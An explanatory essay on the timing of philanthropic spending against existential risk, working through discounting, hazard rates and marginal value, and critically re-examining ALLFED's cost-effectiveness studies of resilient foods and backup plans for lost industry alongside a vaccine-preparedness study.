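# Spending now or later to reduce existential risk

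## What does it mean to compare a dollar now with a dollar later?

An existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. The usual example is an asteroid large enough to wipe out intelligent life. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give a less obvious example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, nobody can escape its surveillance, and it lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone who is left. The definition covers more than extinction because, in a case like this, humanity loses most of its prospects when the regime takes hold, long before the eruption.

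Charitable donors pay for work against such risks, for example research on AI safety, defences against pandemics, and plans for feeding people after a nuclear war. Each donor can spend a dollar today, or invest it and spend a larger sum later. Habits differ a good deal. Universities and foundations usually keep an endowment and spend around 5% of it a year, while most small donors give every year out of income. The philosopher MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, suspects that bias towards the status quo explains much of the difference. (An effective altruist uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time.)

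### Margins, hazards and discounts

The marginal dollar is the next dollar spent, given everything already spent or committed. Average cost-effectiveness is the total good done by a whole budget divided by the size of that budget. The marginal dollar can do much less good than the average, as smallpox eradication shows. By MacAskill's figures, it cost about $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, an average of roughly $27 a life. Donors can't save more lives at that price by giving to smallpox eradication now, because the disease is already gone, and polio and measles have proved harder and more expensive. Timing decisions depend on the marginal dollar, but often people can only estimate the average. In a forum thread on the price of risk reduction, *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, one participant describes a friend who divided all the available money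 by all the remaining risk, then applied a correction to get from the average to a marginal estimate, which depends heavily on that correction.

A hazard rate is the probability per year that a given catastrophe happens. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) uses the term for existential catastrophe as a whole. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over a century at one in six, and a reply in the thread *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk* converts this to a yearly rate of 1 − (1 − 1/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18%. The conversion assumes the risk is the same every year.

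A discount rate is the yearly rate at which someone values benefits less the later they arrive. At a discount rate d, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + d)^t. In September 2026, the British Treasury announced a cut in its headline rate for public projects from 3.5% to 3% (Parashuraman, Reuters), which the chancellor later confirmed in the Budget (University of York, 2026). The cut raises the present value of £100 in thirty years from about £36 to about £41. In the independent study behind the change, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) break the old 3.5% down into 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will be richer, and 1% for catastrophic risk. They also recommended a much lower rate of 1.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which pay off most when society is doing worst. At that rate, the same £100 has a present value of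 about £64.

A philanthropic discount rate also depends on other factors, such as the chance that good opportunities disappear or that the donor loses control of the money. But a higher risk of extinction raises almost any discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which people discount the future more when extinction is more likely, which makes long-term investments look worse to them, even investments in preventing extinction.

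### The basic test

A dollar invested at a yearly return r for t years becomes (1 + r)^t dollars. Write V₀ for the good that the marginal dollar does today and Vₜ for the good that the marginal dollar will do in t years. Waiting wins if

(1 + r)^t × Vₜ > V₀

Waiting is better only if the money grows by a larger factor than the value of the marginal dollar falls. The return has to be measured after inflation, and Vₜ has to allow for the chance that the world, or the money, does not last until time t.

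In an example with invented numbers, a donor has $1 million and can earn 5% a year for twenty years, which turns it into $2.65 million. Spending the $1 million today would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by ten in a million. In twenty years the easy projects will be gone, and each $1 million will lower the chance by only five in a million. Waiting is still better, because the larger sum lowers the chance by 2.65 × 5, or about thirteen in a million. If each $1 million spent later lowered the chance by only three in a million, waiting would achieve about eight in a million, and giving now would be better. The two options are equal when each $1 million spent later lowers the chance by a little under four in a million.

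The example leaves out the chance that a catastrophe comes before the donor has given anything. If the risk is 0.18% a year, the world has a 96% chance of getting through the twenty years, and the example's figure of thirteen drops by less than one. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through is 67%, the figure drops to about nine, and giving now is better. An ordinary estimate of existential risk, used only to discount later spending, therefore does not outweigh an ordinary investment return, so the case for giving now needs a further argument.

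That something is usually a claim about how fast good opportunities deteriorate, and there is little evidence about this. Investors can guess r from more than a century of stock market records, but nothing comparable exists for Vₜ. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an essay in favour of waiting, acknowledges that no simple model or empirical finding describes how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Nobody has measured the quantity that the five and the three in the example represent.

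Finding a better programme may matter more than the investment return. MacAskill calculates that money grows 4.3-fold over thirty years at 5%, and about 7.5-fold at 7%. Saving a life with insecticide-treated bednets costs around $3,500, while the marginal life saved by US government spending costs some $7 million, or two thousand times as much. Learning of a gap that large would help a donor far more than investment returns would. These figures, however, compare different programmes at the same time, so they show how much a discovery could be worth but give little indication of how often a patient donor will make one.

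Paul Christiano derives another form of the test in *Giving now vs later*. He argues that the benefits of a gift spread to more and more people until they grow no faster than the world economy, so a year's delay gains a year of market returns and loses a year of economic growth. This is his reply to the popular argument that donors should give at once because the very poor can earn 20% or more a year on extra money, while shares earn about 5%. He says the higher return lasts only for a while. On this view, a donor should hurry only if the multiplier on a gift (the extra boost it gets before its effects slow to the general growth rate) is shrinking faster than the market return minus the growth rate.

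Growth affects the existential-risk version of the calculation differently, through wages. If the money pays researchers, and their real wages rise by 2% a year, then the $2.65 million in the example will hire only as many people as $1.79 million would today. Any estimate of the fall in Vₜ has to include this effect.

### When to split a budget

The test gives one answer for a single dollar, but spending a large budget uses up the best projects and so lowers the value of each further dollar. Many models assume that each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good, which means the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Suppose a foundation has $5 million. The table gives invented figures for the good each successive million would do, and the right-hand column already includes investment growth.

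| | Spent now | Invested and spent later |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 10 | 7 |
| Second million | 8 | 6 |
| Third million | 6 | 5 |
| Fourth million | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth million | 2 | 3 |

Spending everything now does 30 units of good, and saving everything does 25. Spending three million now and two million later does 37. The foundation should put its whole budget in one period only if the last dollar spent there still does more good than the first dollar spent in any other period. Here the fifth million spent now does 2 and the first million saved does 7, so the foundation should split its budget. If the returns to spending now fell more slowly and the fifth million still did 8, the foundation should spend everything now. When it splits the budget, it should choose amounts so that the last dollar in each period does equal good, counting growth.

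The table treats its columns as independent, but for existential risk they often are not. If money spent now lowers the risk permanently, less risk remains for later money to remove. The values in the right-hand column then fall as more is spent now, so putting the whole budget into one period looks better. When protection wears off, as with a stockpile that expires, later money can still remove nearly as much risk as before, which favours spreading the budget out.

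### What pushes each way

One reason to spend now is that a catastrophe may happen before money saved for later is spent. MacAskill considers this only a mild reason, citing the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Another reason is that training researchers or building up an organisation takes years, and having more money later can shorten that time only so much. Finishing a plan a year sooner also provides one more year of protection.

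The value of a dollar given later also depends on how much other people are giving by then. Americans have given about 2% of national income to charity for decades, so their giving rose with their incomes, from $75 billion in 1975 to $410 billion in 2017, adjusted for inflation. If funding for a particular cause grows in the same way, a dollar given later adds to a larger total and does less. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) adds that only people working today can do anything about dangers that arrive early, while many people will have the chance to work on those that arrive late.

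Investment returns are the most obvious reason to wait and the easiest to quantify. Knowledge also improves with time, for most donors whether or not they give, although some of it comes only from funding research or a young organisation and seeing what happens. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an article on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, points out that future risks may also be larger than present ones, in which case a dollar saved for later would have more risk to reduce. The article also mentions short-sightedness as a reason to act on near risks, since people have a poor idea of what distant risks will look like and so can target close ones better. This supports working on near risks today, but if anything it is a reason to save the money meant for distant risks.

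### Risks of any year and risks of arrival

Nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a severe solar storm could happen in any year, so the total risk grows the longer people are exposed. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 1% over ten years and 2% over twenty. A donor who waits twenty years to pay for protection provides none during that time. Other risks are tied to a particular event. The main example is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do about everything a human mind can do. The danger is concentrated around AGI's arrival, so safety depends on how much preparation exists by then.

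The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these state risks and step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* argues that, other things equal, any-year risks call for action as soon as possible, while there is no general presumption about when to act on arrival risks. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive in 2040, safety research finished in 2032 would protect people no better than research finished in 2039, unless someone built on it in between. If AGI might arrive in 2030, money held back until 2035 will be useless if it does. So a donor comparing dates needs a hazard rate for nuclear war, but for AGI needs AI timelines, which are probabilities for when it will arrive.

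The article also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is man-made and man-made risks tend to be tied to transitions. This inference is loose, since nuclear war is man-made but could happen in any year.

The two sorts of risk interact. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that delaying AI far beyond human ability would leave humanity exposed to other risks for longer. Once such AI arrived, total risk would probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the AI could prevent all the others. If that is right, there may be very little existential risk left to reduce with money saved until then.

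### One donor and the whole field

A donor with $10,000 to give does not noticeably change the value of the marginal dollar in a field that spends many millions. For that donor, V₀ and Vₜ are fixed, so the basic test applies as it stands and the whole gift should go to whichever date comes out ahead. A very large foundation does change the value of the marginal dollar, as do a field's funders taken together, so they need the splitting rule and must choose a spending rate, the share of capital spent in a year. When MacAskill wrote, the foundation Good Ventures had potential assets of $11 billion and gave away a little over $200 million a year, a spending rate of about 2%.

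Whether a small donor should spend now or save therefore depends on what other funders do. In the table, if the others have committed four million to spending now and nothing to saving, the next million does 2 units of good if spent now and 7 if saved. The donor should save it, even though the field as a whole should spend most of its money now. If the others had saved everything, the donor should spend now.

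Donors also react to one another. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who care about the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest versions, only the less patient funders spend early and only the more patient spend late, so the cause receives money at both dates even though no single funder splits a budget between them.

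## What is gained if preparation is finished a year sooner?

A donor who holds on to money for another year earns a year's return on it, but the world also goes that year without whatever the money would have bought. For a catastrophe that could strike in any year, three quantities decide how much that gap costs. Write h for the hazard rate, L for the share of humanity's far-future potential that the catastrophe would destroy, and m for the share of that loss that the preparation would avert. (Far-future potential is the total value humanity could still realise.) One more year of readiness is then worth

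h × L × m

The acceleration value is the good done by having a given level of preparation in place one year sooner. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would destroy 20% of humanity's potential, and preparation would halve the damage. The expected loss is then 0.2% of humanity's potential in a year without preparation and 0.1% in a year with it. Finishing a year sooner therefore saves 0.1% of that potential on average, which is worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

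Records provide some evidence about h, though often not much. They provide almost none about L and m, because no modern civilisation has gone through a nuclear winter or lost all its electricity. The only published attempts to estimate every quantity in the formula for such events come from a small group of researchers, most of them connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that works on feeding people after a global disaster.

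### Backup plans for lost industry and lost sunlight

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) ask what would happen if electricity failed across the world. The cause might be an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyber attack, or several nuclear weapons exploding high in the atmosphere. Each explosion would send out a pulse that disables electrical equipment over part of a continent. Fuel extraction and fertiliser production would stop, and stored food would last a few months. Protecting the world's grids against storms and pulses would cost around $100 billion.

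The backup plan in the study costs about $30 million. Of this, $5 million would pay for ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 small receivers, all with their own power supply. This would put 80% of the world's people within a day's journey on foot or by animal (about 40 km) of a receiver that can print instructions. The instructions would explain how to make water safe, keep warm, build hand tools and hitch a car to a horse. The rest of the money would pay for testing the instructions on untrained people and for government plans on where to move everyone.

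*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) considers a nuclear war between the United States and Russia whose smoke blocks the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food. By one estimate, which assumes no aid and no migration, about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would die if the darkness lasted five years. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and filling the stores quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime. The study instead proposes spending roughly $100 million on plans, research and pilot plants for resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight. These foods include seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Mass production would begin only after the disaster.

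Both studies also cover smaller disasters, in which the world suddenly loses about a tenth of its industry or harvest. These strongly affect the results.

### Where the inputs came from

The models use a Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times to produce a spread of results. Each model has two sets of inputs. David Denkenberger chose most of one set and filled in some of the rest from other people's opinions. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the other set himself.

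For industry, the outside opinions came from the audience at a talk at Effective Altruism Global, a 2018 conference in San Francisco. They estimated the share of humanity's potential that a worldwide loss of industry would destroy by choosing one of four ranges: under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, or 10% to 100%. They then chose again, supposing that someone had spent $30 million on preparation. Each answer counts as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so anyone who chose the top range counts as having answered 30%, whether they had 12% or 90% in mind. Half the audience chose the top range, and their answers account for about 15 of the 16 percentage points in the average.

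For food, ALLFED sent a survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Four of them had ties to ALLFED, and two had co-written the study. The survey asked how much of humanity's potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy, how much of this loss ALLFED's work had already averted, and how much more of it $100 million would avert. It asked the same three questions about a sudden 10% fall in the world's harvest. In each run, the computer picked one of the eight answers at random.

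Denkenberger supplied the hazard rates for this version. For nuclear war, he started from a published analysis of how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch by mistake, and lowered its estimate because no such war had happened in 47 years. His estimate excludes deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so it is too low if anything. Sandberg used the 77 years without any nuclear war and got much the same figure.

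The hazard rates for industry are less certain. One estimate in the study puts the chance of a solar storm as large as the Carrington event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines, at 0.033% a year. Another estimate, that such storms occur more than once a century, makes them at least thirty times as likely. The study had no estimate to cite for a cyber attack that halts industry everywhere.

### Rebuilding the figures

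When inputs vary independently, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Readers can therefore check the acceleration values by hand by multiplying the average inputs. The table shows this calculation for both studies.

| | Hazard rate per year | Potential lost | Share of loss averted | Gain from one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Food, survey version** | | | | |
| Nuclear war | 0.6% | 42% | 30% | 0.076% |
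| 10% food shortfall | 3% | 13% | 30% | 0.117% |
| **Food, Sandberg's inputs** | | | | |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 7% | 20% | 0.007% |
| 10% food shortfall | 0.9% | 0.03% | 30% | 0.00008% |
| **Industry, poll version** | | | | |
| Global loss | 0.3% | 16% | 40% | 0.019% |
| 10% loss | 3% | 13% | 12% | 0.047% |
| **Industry, Sandberg's inputs** | | | | |
| Global loss | 0.09% | 7% | 3% | 0.00019% |
| 10% loss | 0.4% | 0.03% | 5% | 0.000006% |

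For food, the survey version gives 0.19% of humanity's potential for each year gained, and Denkenberger and colleagues report 0.2%. Sandberg's inputs give 0.007%, against a reported 0.008%. For industry, the poll version gives 0.066%, against a reported 0.07%, and Sandberg's inputs give 0.0002%, against a reported 0.00017%. Rounding probably explains most of the small differences. The models also subtract a small amount for moral hazard, the possibility that governments take more risks once they know a backup plan exists.

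One input in the table differs from the text of the industry study, which says that Sandberg expected a 10% loss of industry to destroy 0.4% of humanity's potential. His range for this input is 0.001% to 0.1%, with an average of about 0.03%. Using 0.4% would make the total 0.00027%, much further from the reported figure, so 0.4% looks like a slip.

The results behind these averages vary widely. In the survey version of the food model, the middle 90% of results run from 0.001% to 0.6% a year, a factor of 600. In the poll version for industry, they run from 0.00009% to 0.4%, a factor of more than 4,000. Averages like these depend heavily on the most alarming answers. Sandberg's ranges are much narrower, but they only reflect that one person was fairly sure of his own guesses.

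### One survey answer does most of the work

The two versions of the food model differ by a factor of about 25, and the two versions of the industry model by a factor of about 400. For food, most of the difference comes from L, especially the figure of 13% for the smaller disasters, compared with Sandberg's 0.03%. The hazard rates explain little of it.

That 13% is the average answer to a single survey question. It accounts for 60% of the acceleration value in the survey version of the food model. It also accounts for about 70% in the poll version of the industry model, which uses the food survey's figure because nobody asked the conference audience about a 10% loss of industry. So the larger headline number in both studies depends mainly on what eight people, half of them with ties to ALLFED, said about a 10% fall in the harvest.

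If Sandberg's 0.03% is used instead, the survey version of the food model drops from 0.19% to 0.076%. That is still about eleven times his result, mostly because the respondents thought a nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential, while he thought 7%. The poll version for industry drops to 0.019%, a hundred times his result for industry. The difference in m contributes most to this gap, since the audience's answers imply that $30 million of preparation would avert 40% of the loss, while Sandberg thought it would avert 3%.

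The 13% estimate may be too high. The survey's two examples of such a disaster were a regional nuclear war and a volcanic eruption as large as the one behind the unusually cold summer of 1816. Humanity has been through an eruption of that kind with no obvious loss of its long-run prospects. The respondents may have been thinking of nuclear war, or of a food crisis that sets off a larger war, which Denkenberger and colleagues mention as a possible route to lasting harm. But the 3% hazard rate covers the whole class of disasters, most of which would presumably be milder than a nuclear war.

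The inputs also fit badly with another part of the same study. In the survey version, the expected loss of humanity's potential each year is 0.6% × 42% from nuclear war and 3% × 13% from food shortfalls, or 0.64% in total. At that rate, humanity could expect to lose about 47% of its potential to these two causes over a century. Yet the half of the model that deals with AI uses a figure of 16% for total existential risk over the next hundred years, close to Toby Ord's one in six. The two measures are not quite the same, because a disaster that destroys a tenth of humanity's potential counts towards the 47% but would not count as an existential catastrophe. Even so, it is hard to believe both. Sandberg's inputs imply a loss of about 3.5% over a century, which is well within the 16%.

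Anyone who accepts Ord's overall estimate has a reason to put the value of finishing preparations for food shortages a year sooner much nearer to 0.008% than to 0.2%. But none of this shows that Sandberg is right, and he had no data on lasting harm from food shortages either.

### What the evaluators said

The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, commissioned three reviews of the food study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Bates, Hanea and Janzwood (2023) gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100, and all three thought the question important.

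Alex Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years, was the harshest critic. He said that eight replies are very few for a quantitative survey, and that survey designers know which answers would make their paper interesting. He suggested rerunning the model without the answers from the authors and others linked to ALLFED. He also said Sandberg's version was in effect another survey with one respondent, and thought Sandberg had probably seen the other version's results before choosing his inputs.

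Denkenberger and colleagues concede much of this. They write that they would expect ALLFED members to overestimate both the damage from nuclear war and the benefits of resilient foods, and that the wording of the questions presupposes that the war does lasting harm and that preparation helps. Bates objects that they treat this as part of the unavoidable uncertainty about the far future, when a larger and more independent panel would have removed much of it.

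According to the published reply, Sandberg had not seen the inputs of the survey version. This is easy to believe, since someone copying the survey would hardly have put 0.03% where it had 13%. The reply does not include the suggested test of leaving out the ALLFED answers, although it would have been easy and, given how much depends on one question, informative.

Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, was less concerned about the conflict of interest. He noted that three of the four authors were associated with ALLFED, which could gain financially if funders followed the paper's advice. But he thought that people who study a subject closely usually have a stake in it, and that the authors had disclosed theirs adequately. He also disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had sat on his dissertation committee. Readers who know about the conflict have a reason to be careful, but they still can't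 tell how much to lower the 42%, the 13% and the 30%.

One of Bates's two objections to the claim that a modest programme would avert so much of the harm concerned the price. By his reckoning, the authors were claiming that about $86 million would remove roughly 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, which he called "prima facie absurd". He could find no money budgeted for spreading the knowledge or for raw materials, and the model seemed to assume that food distribution would survive the war. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that their figures cover only work done before a disaster, and that this work would make feeding people afterwards cheaper than relying on stored food.

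Bates's other objection was about the smaller disasters. According to the study, resilient foods would help after a 10% shortfall because ordinary food would become too expensive for the poor. Bates replied that if resilient foods could be produced cheaply enough to help, whoever made them would earn enormous profits in such a crisis, so companies might well develop them without charity. To the extent that they would, the donor's contribution to m is smaller than 30%.

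Anca Hanea, a risk analysis specialist, gave the highest rating but found many modelling choices unexplained. She asked whether food disasters and AI risk are independent, as the model assumes. The authors replied that the two risks surely interact in many ways, and that working these out was beyond the paper's scope.

Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this study alone. The authors said they had wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety. This disagreement about where the money should come from matters less for timing than the one about m and the budget, because m and the budget both enter the comparison between preparing this year and next year.

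### What it costs to hurry

Whether a gain such as 0.2% of everything humanity could achieve justifies acting at once depends on the added cost of spending a year sooner, not on the whole budget. If a donor will spend $100 million on resilient foods in any case, spending it this year costs only the return that the money would have earned by next year, which at 5% is $5 million.

| | Budget | One year's return at 5% | Reported gain from one year | Gain per $1 million of lost return |
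|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, survey version | $100 million | $5 million | 0.2% | 400 in a million |
| Food, Sandberg's inputs | $40 million | $2 million | 0.008% | 40 in a million |
| Industry, poll version | $30 million | $1.5 million | 0.07% | 470 in a million |
| Industry, Sandberg's inputs | $50 million | $2.5 million | 0.00017% | 0.7 in a million |

The last column shows how much of humanity's potential a donor saves, on average, for each $1 million of investment return given up. Whether hurrying is worthwhile depends on what else that $1 million could do. The donor in the earlier invented example could use it to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by ten in a million. Compared with that, hurrying is clearly the better use of the money in all four cases except the last, where it is clearly worse.

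Denkenberger and colleagues give two figures for industry that differ by a factor of 400, then write, "Either way, there is great urgency to get prepared." The higher figure supports this, but the lower one does so only if a donor could not do much more good by spending $2.5 million on something else.

For food, the case for hurrying holds under more pessimistic assumptions. If the programme costs ten times as much as the authors thought, the lost return is also ten times larger, and the gain per $1 million falls to 40 in a million in the survey version and 4 in a million with Sandberg's inputs. Only the gain in the survey version is still larger than that of the invented alternative.

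The calculation assumes that spending money a year sooner gets the work done a year sooner. In a field with few trained people, extra money might go unspent or go to weaker projects. The paper argues that much of the expertise already exists in industry and universities, and that a funder can draw on it by inviting proposals. For example, people who work on biofuels already know how to turn plant fibre into sugar, and there are plenty of shortwave radio engineers. If this is right, these programmes can grow much faster than a field that has to train its own researchers.

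That is one of their main reasons for recommending that donors spend most of the money within the next few years. Another is that most of these disasters could happen tomorrow. They also cite an earlier estimate that preparing for 10% food shortfalls would return between 100% and 5,000,000% a year, with a monetary value assigned to lives saved in the present generation. Even at the bottom of that range, a year of readiness is worth as much as the whole programme costs, while holding the money for a year earns about 5%. The argument is sound if the estimate is, and it doesn't depend on guesses about the far future. But the estimate comes from Denkenberger and a co-author of both studies, and its range spans a factor of 50,000, which makes it very imprecise.

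More unusually, the food study suggests that early spending could pay for later spending. After a disaster, a rich country that had only stored food to rely on would pay enormous sums to feed its people. Donors could fund the preparation now, in return for a contract for a share of what the government saves, and put the proceeds into AI safety. The contract would pay out only if the disaster happened and the government was still able and willing to honour it, so this seems a weak reason to hurry.

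The work has gone more slowly than hoped. Three years after the food study, the review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) listed trials of rapid deployment and economic analyses among the research still needed, and called on governments to draw up national plans.

### Preparation that wears out

The formula counts the year of protection gained at the beginning and assumes that none is lost at the end. Suppose a backup plan works for twenty years and nobody renews it. If it is ready at the start of 2027, it protects through the end of 2046. A year's delay would move that period to 2028 through 2047, so finishing sooner adds protection in 2027 but removes it in 2047.

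With a constant hazard rate, a year of protection in 2027 is worth only slightly more than a year of protection in 2047, and only because the catastrophe may already have happened by then. At 0.6% a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the twenty years from 2027 to 2046 is about 11%, so the gain from finishing a year sooner is only about 11% of what the formula gives.

A falling hazard rate makes the swap more attractive, because the donor gives up protection in a safer later year to gain it in a more dangerous earlier one. The hazard rate falls in the food model because each further year without a nuclear war is some evidence that the yearly risk is low. In the survey version, the estimate drops from about 0.8% in 2022 to about 0.6% after another twenty years without one. With these figures, a twenty-year plan that nobody renews keeps about 30% of the formula's value. A rising hazard rate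 can make it better to finish later.

So it matters why a preparation stops working. Sandberg estimated that the industry plan would last twenty years because its radios wear out. He allowed about 75 years for resilient foods, roughly the time the world takes to replace its industrial plant, because instructions for converting today's factories will be of little use once those factories are gone. Both lifetimes are counted from when the preparation is finished, so finishing it sooner also means it stops working sooner.

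If a new technology makes the preparation obsolete, it does so on the same date no matter when the preparation began. Denkenberger and colleagues expect AGI to make resilient foods obsolete, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a failed harvest. If AGI arrives at the start of 2040, a plan ready in 2027 gives thirteen years of protection and a plan ready in 2028 gives twelve. Finishing a year sooner then adds a full year of protection, so the formula holds in full.

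It also holds if someone keeps the preparation going indefinitely. The authors seem to have this in mind, because they recommend a smaller continuing budget after the first few years to maintain readiness. The donor then has to count the upkeep for the additional year as well as the lost return. This upkeep should be cheap for written plans and occasional training, but for anything with a short shelf life it can exceed the original cost. *Economic Analysis of Pandemic Influenza Vaccination Strategies in Singapore* models stockpiles of flu vaccine that last three or five years, with a pandemic arriving after 10, 30 or 50 years. If the pandemic arrives after 30 years, a country with a five-year stockpile has to buy it about six times before using it.

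Studies that assume an early catastrophe understate the cost of maintaining preparations. *Cost-effectiveness of Pharmaceutical-based Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Strategies* found that most of the flu measures it examined were worth the money. It attributed this partly to its assumption that a severe pandemic would occur within about five years, which kept the cost of maintaining a stockpile low.

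### Vaccine factories before the next pandemic

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates the value of preparing for pandemics in advance, using much better data and including the cost of upkeep. It compares two policies. Under one, governments build vaccine factories and secure supplies for them now. Under the other, they wait for a pandemic and then build as fast as they can, roughly as happened with COVID-19.

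Large pandemics are rare, so the estimate of the hazard rate draws on two periods. Records of epidemics since 1600 indicate how common large ones are relative to small ones, and records from the last twenty years indicate how often epidemics of any size now occur. Together they give a chance of about 1% a year of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. Counting deaths, lost economic output and lost schooling, and valuing each life at $1.3 million, the expected loss is $712 billion a year. Deaths make up nearly three quarters of this. Under other plausible assumptions, the total ranges from about $350 billion to $2.1 trillion a year.

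The proposed vaccine programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that. It would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months, less than half the time it would take otherwise. After subtracting costs, it is worth over $500 billion more than waiting, counting all future years at a discount rate of 4%.

Postponing the programme by a year would lose about 4% of $500 billion, or $20 billion, if it would be worth just as much when started later. The study assumes that the value people place on their lives grows with incomes, at 1.6% a year. If the benefits of the whole programme grow at that rate, the loss is nearer $12 billion. Both figures are net of upkeep and of what the $60 billion could have earned at 4%. The same kind of head start is worth far more once a pandemic has begun than in an ordinary year, when the chance of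 one is low. The study cites an estimate that having annual capacity for 1.5 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion.

The gain of $500 billion is only about 3% of the $17.8 trillion in total losses that Glennerster and colleagues expect from future pandemics. Respondents to the food survey thought that $100 million would avert 30% of the lasting harm from a nuclear war. The two estimates are not directly comparable, since the vaccine figure is net of costs and measures the improvement over a world that would make vaccines anyway. Hardly anyone has prepared to feed people without sunlight, and early work on a neglected problem can achieve a lot. Still, in a careful study of a well-understood technology, spending $60 billion removes only a few per cent of the harm, which makes Bates's doubts about the food programme look reasonable.

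The vaccine study leaves out the worst pandemics. It caps severity at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, about 18 deaths per 1,000 people a year, because the data are of little use beyond that. A donor who cares mainly about existential risk would want to add the chance of something much deadlier, and would again have to guess L and m.

Even the 1% is open to dispute. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) cites another forecast in which a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 comes at least once every fifty years. That would double the hazard rate and roughly double the benefit of having the factories ready a year sooner, without changing the cost of building them.

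## Why is the next dollar worth so much more or less than the average dollar?

In a $100 million programme for resilient foods, the first million might pay people to write instructions and make sure governments know about them, while the last million might pay for part of one more pilot plant. The studies of backup plans for food and industry estimate the average return over the whole budget, then calculate the return on the next dollar by assuming how returns change as spending grows.

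They use the common assumption that each doubling of total spending does equal good, known as logarithmic returns. If a field has spent M dollars so far, the good it has done is, up to a constant,

k × ln(M)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and k is larger in fields where money achieves more. Going from $1 million to $2 million adds about 0.69k, and so does going from $50 million to $100 million. The next dollar is worth the slope of this curve:

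k / M

A budget that raises total spending from M₀ to M₁ does k × ln(M₁/M₀) of good, so its average dollar is worth

k × ln(M₁/M₀) / (M₁ − M₀)

Dividing k/M₀ by this average gives the value of the next dollar relative to the average dollar. The k cancels, so this ratio depends only on where spending starts and stops.

When Denkenberger and colleagues wrote their food study, people had put less than $1 million into preparing resilient foods for a disaster, mostly as volunteer time. Raising spending from $1 million to $100 million is worth an average of 0.047k per million dollars. The next dollar is worth about 21 times that average, at k per million, and the last dollar about a fifth of it, at 0.01k per million. For lost industry, Denkenberger and colleagues put past spending at under $100,000 and the budget at $30 million, which makes the next dollar worth about 52 times the average and the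 last about a sixth of it.

The text of the food study seems to misstate the multiples for the next dollar. It gives 5 in the survey version and 3 with Sandberg's inputs, but the study's table of results implies about 20 and 10. The formula gives 21 for the survey version and 11 with Sandberg's inputs, which include a $40 million budget.

### Backup plans against AI safety

Both studies compare the good done by a dollar spent on their plans with the good done by one more dollar for AGI safety research after that field has received $3 billion. In the table, a 6 means six times as much good on average, and the percentage is the share of the model's runs in which a dollar spent on the backup plan did more good.

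| | Last dollar | Average dollar | Next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, survey version | 6 (84%) | 20 (92%) | 400 (98%) |
| Food, Sandberg's inputs | 4 (93%) | 10 (97%) | 100 (99%) |
| Industry, poll version | 20 (88%) | 100 (95%) | 5,000 (over 99%) |
| Industry, Sandberg's inputs | 0.05 (50%) | 0.2 (76%) | 20 (99%) |

In the bottom row, with Sandberg's inputs, the average dollar for industry does a fifth as much good as a dollar for AGI safety, yet industry does more good in 76% of runs. Both can be true because the results for AGI safety are much more spread out. For each $1 million, the middle 90% of runs range from 0.008 to 5 millionths of humanity's potential for AGI safety, and from 0.1 to 8 millionths for industry. A typical run is near the geometric middle of its range, which is about 0.2 for AGI safety and 0.9 for industry. So industry usually does more good, but in a few runs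 AGI safety does so much good that its average is higher.

The percentages are probably more robust than the ratios, as Denkenberger and colleagues believe, but they leave out how much is won or lost. For example, a donor who wants to do the most good on average should turn down a bet with a 75% chance of winning one dollar and a 25% chance of losing twenty.

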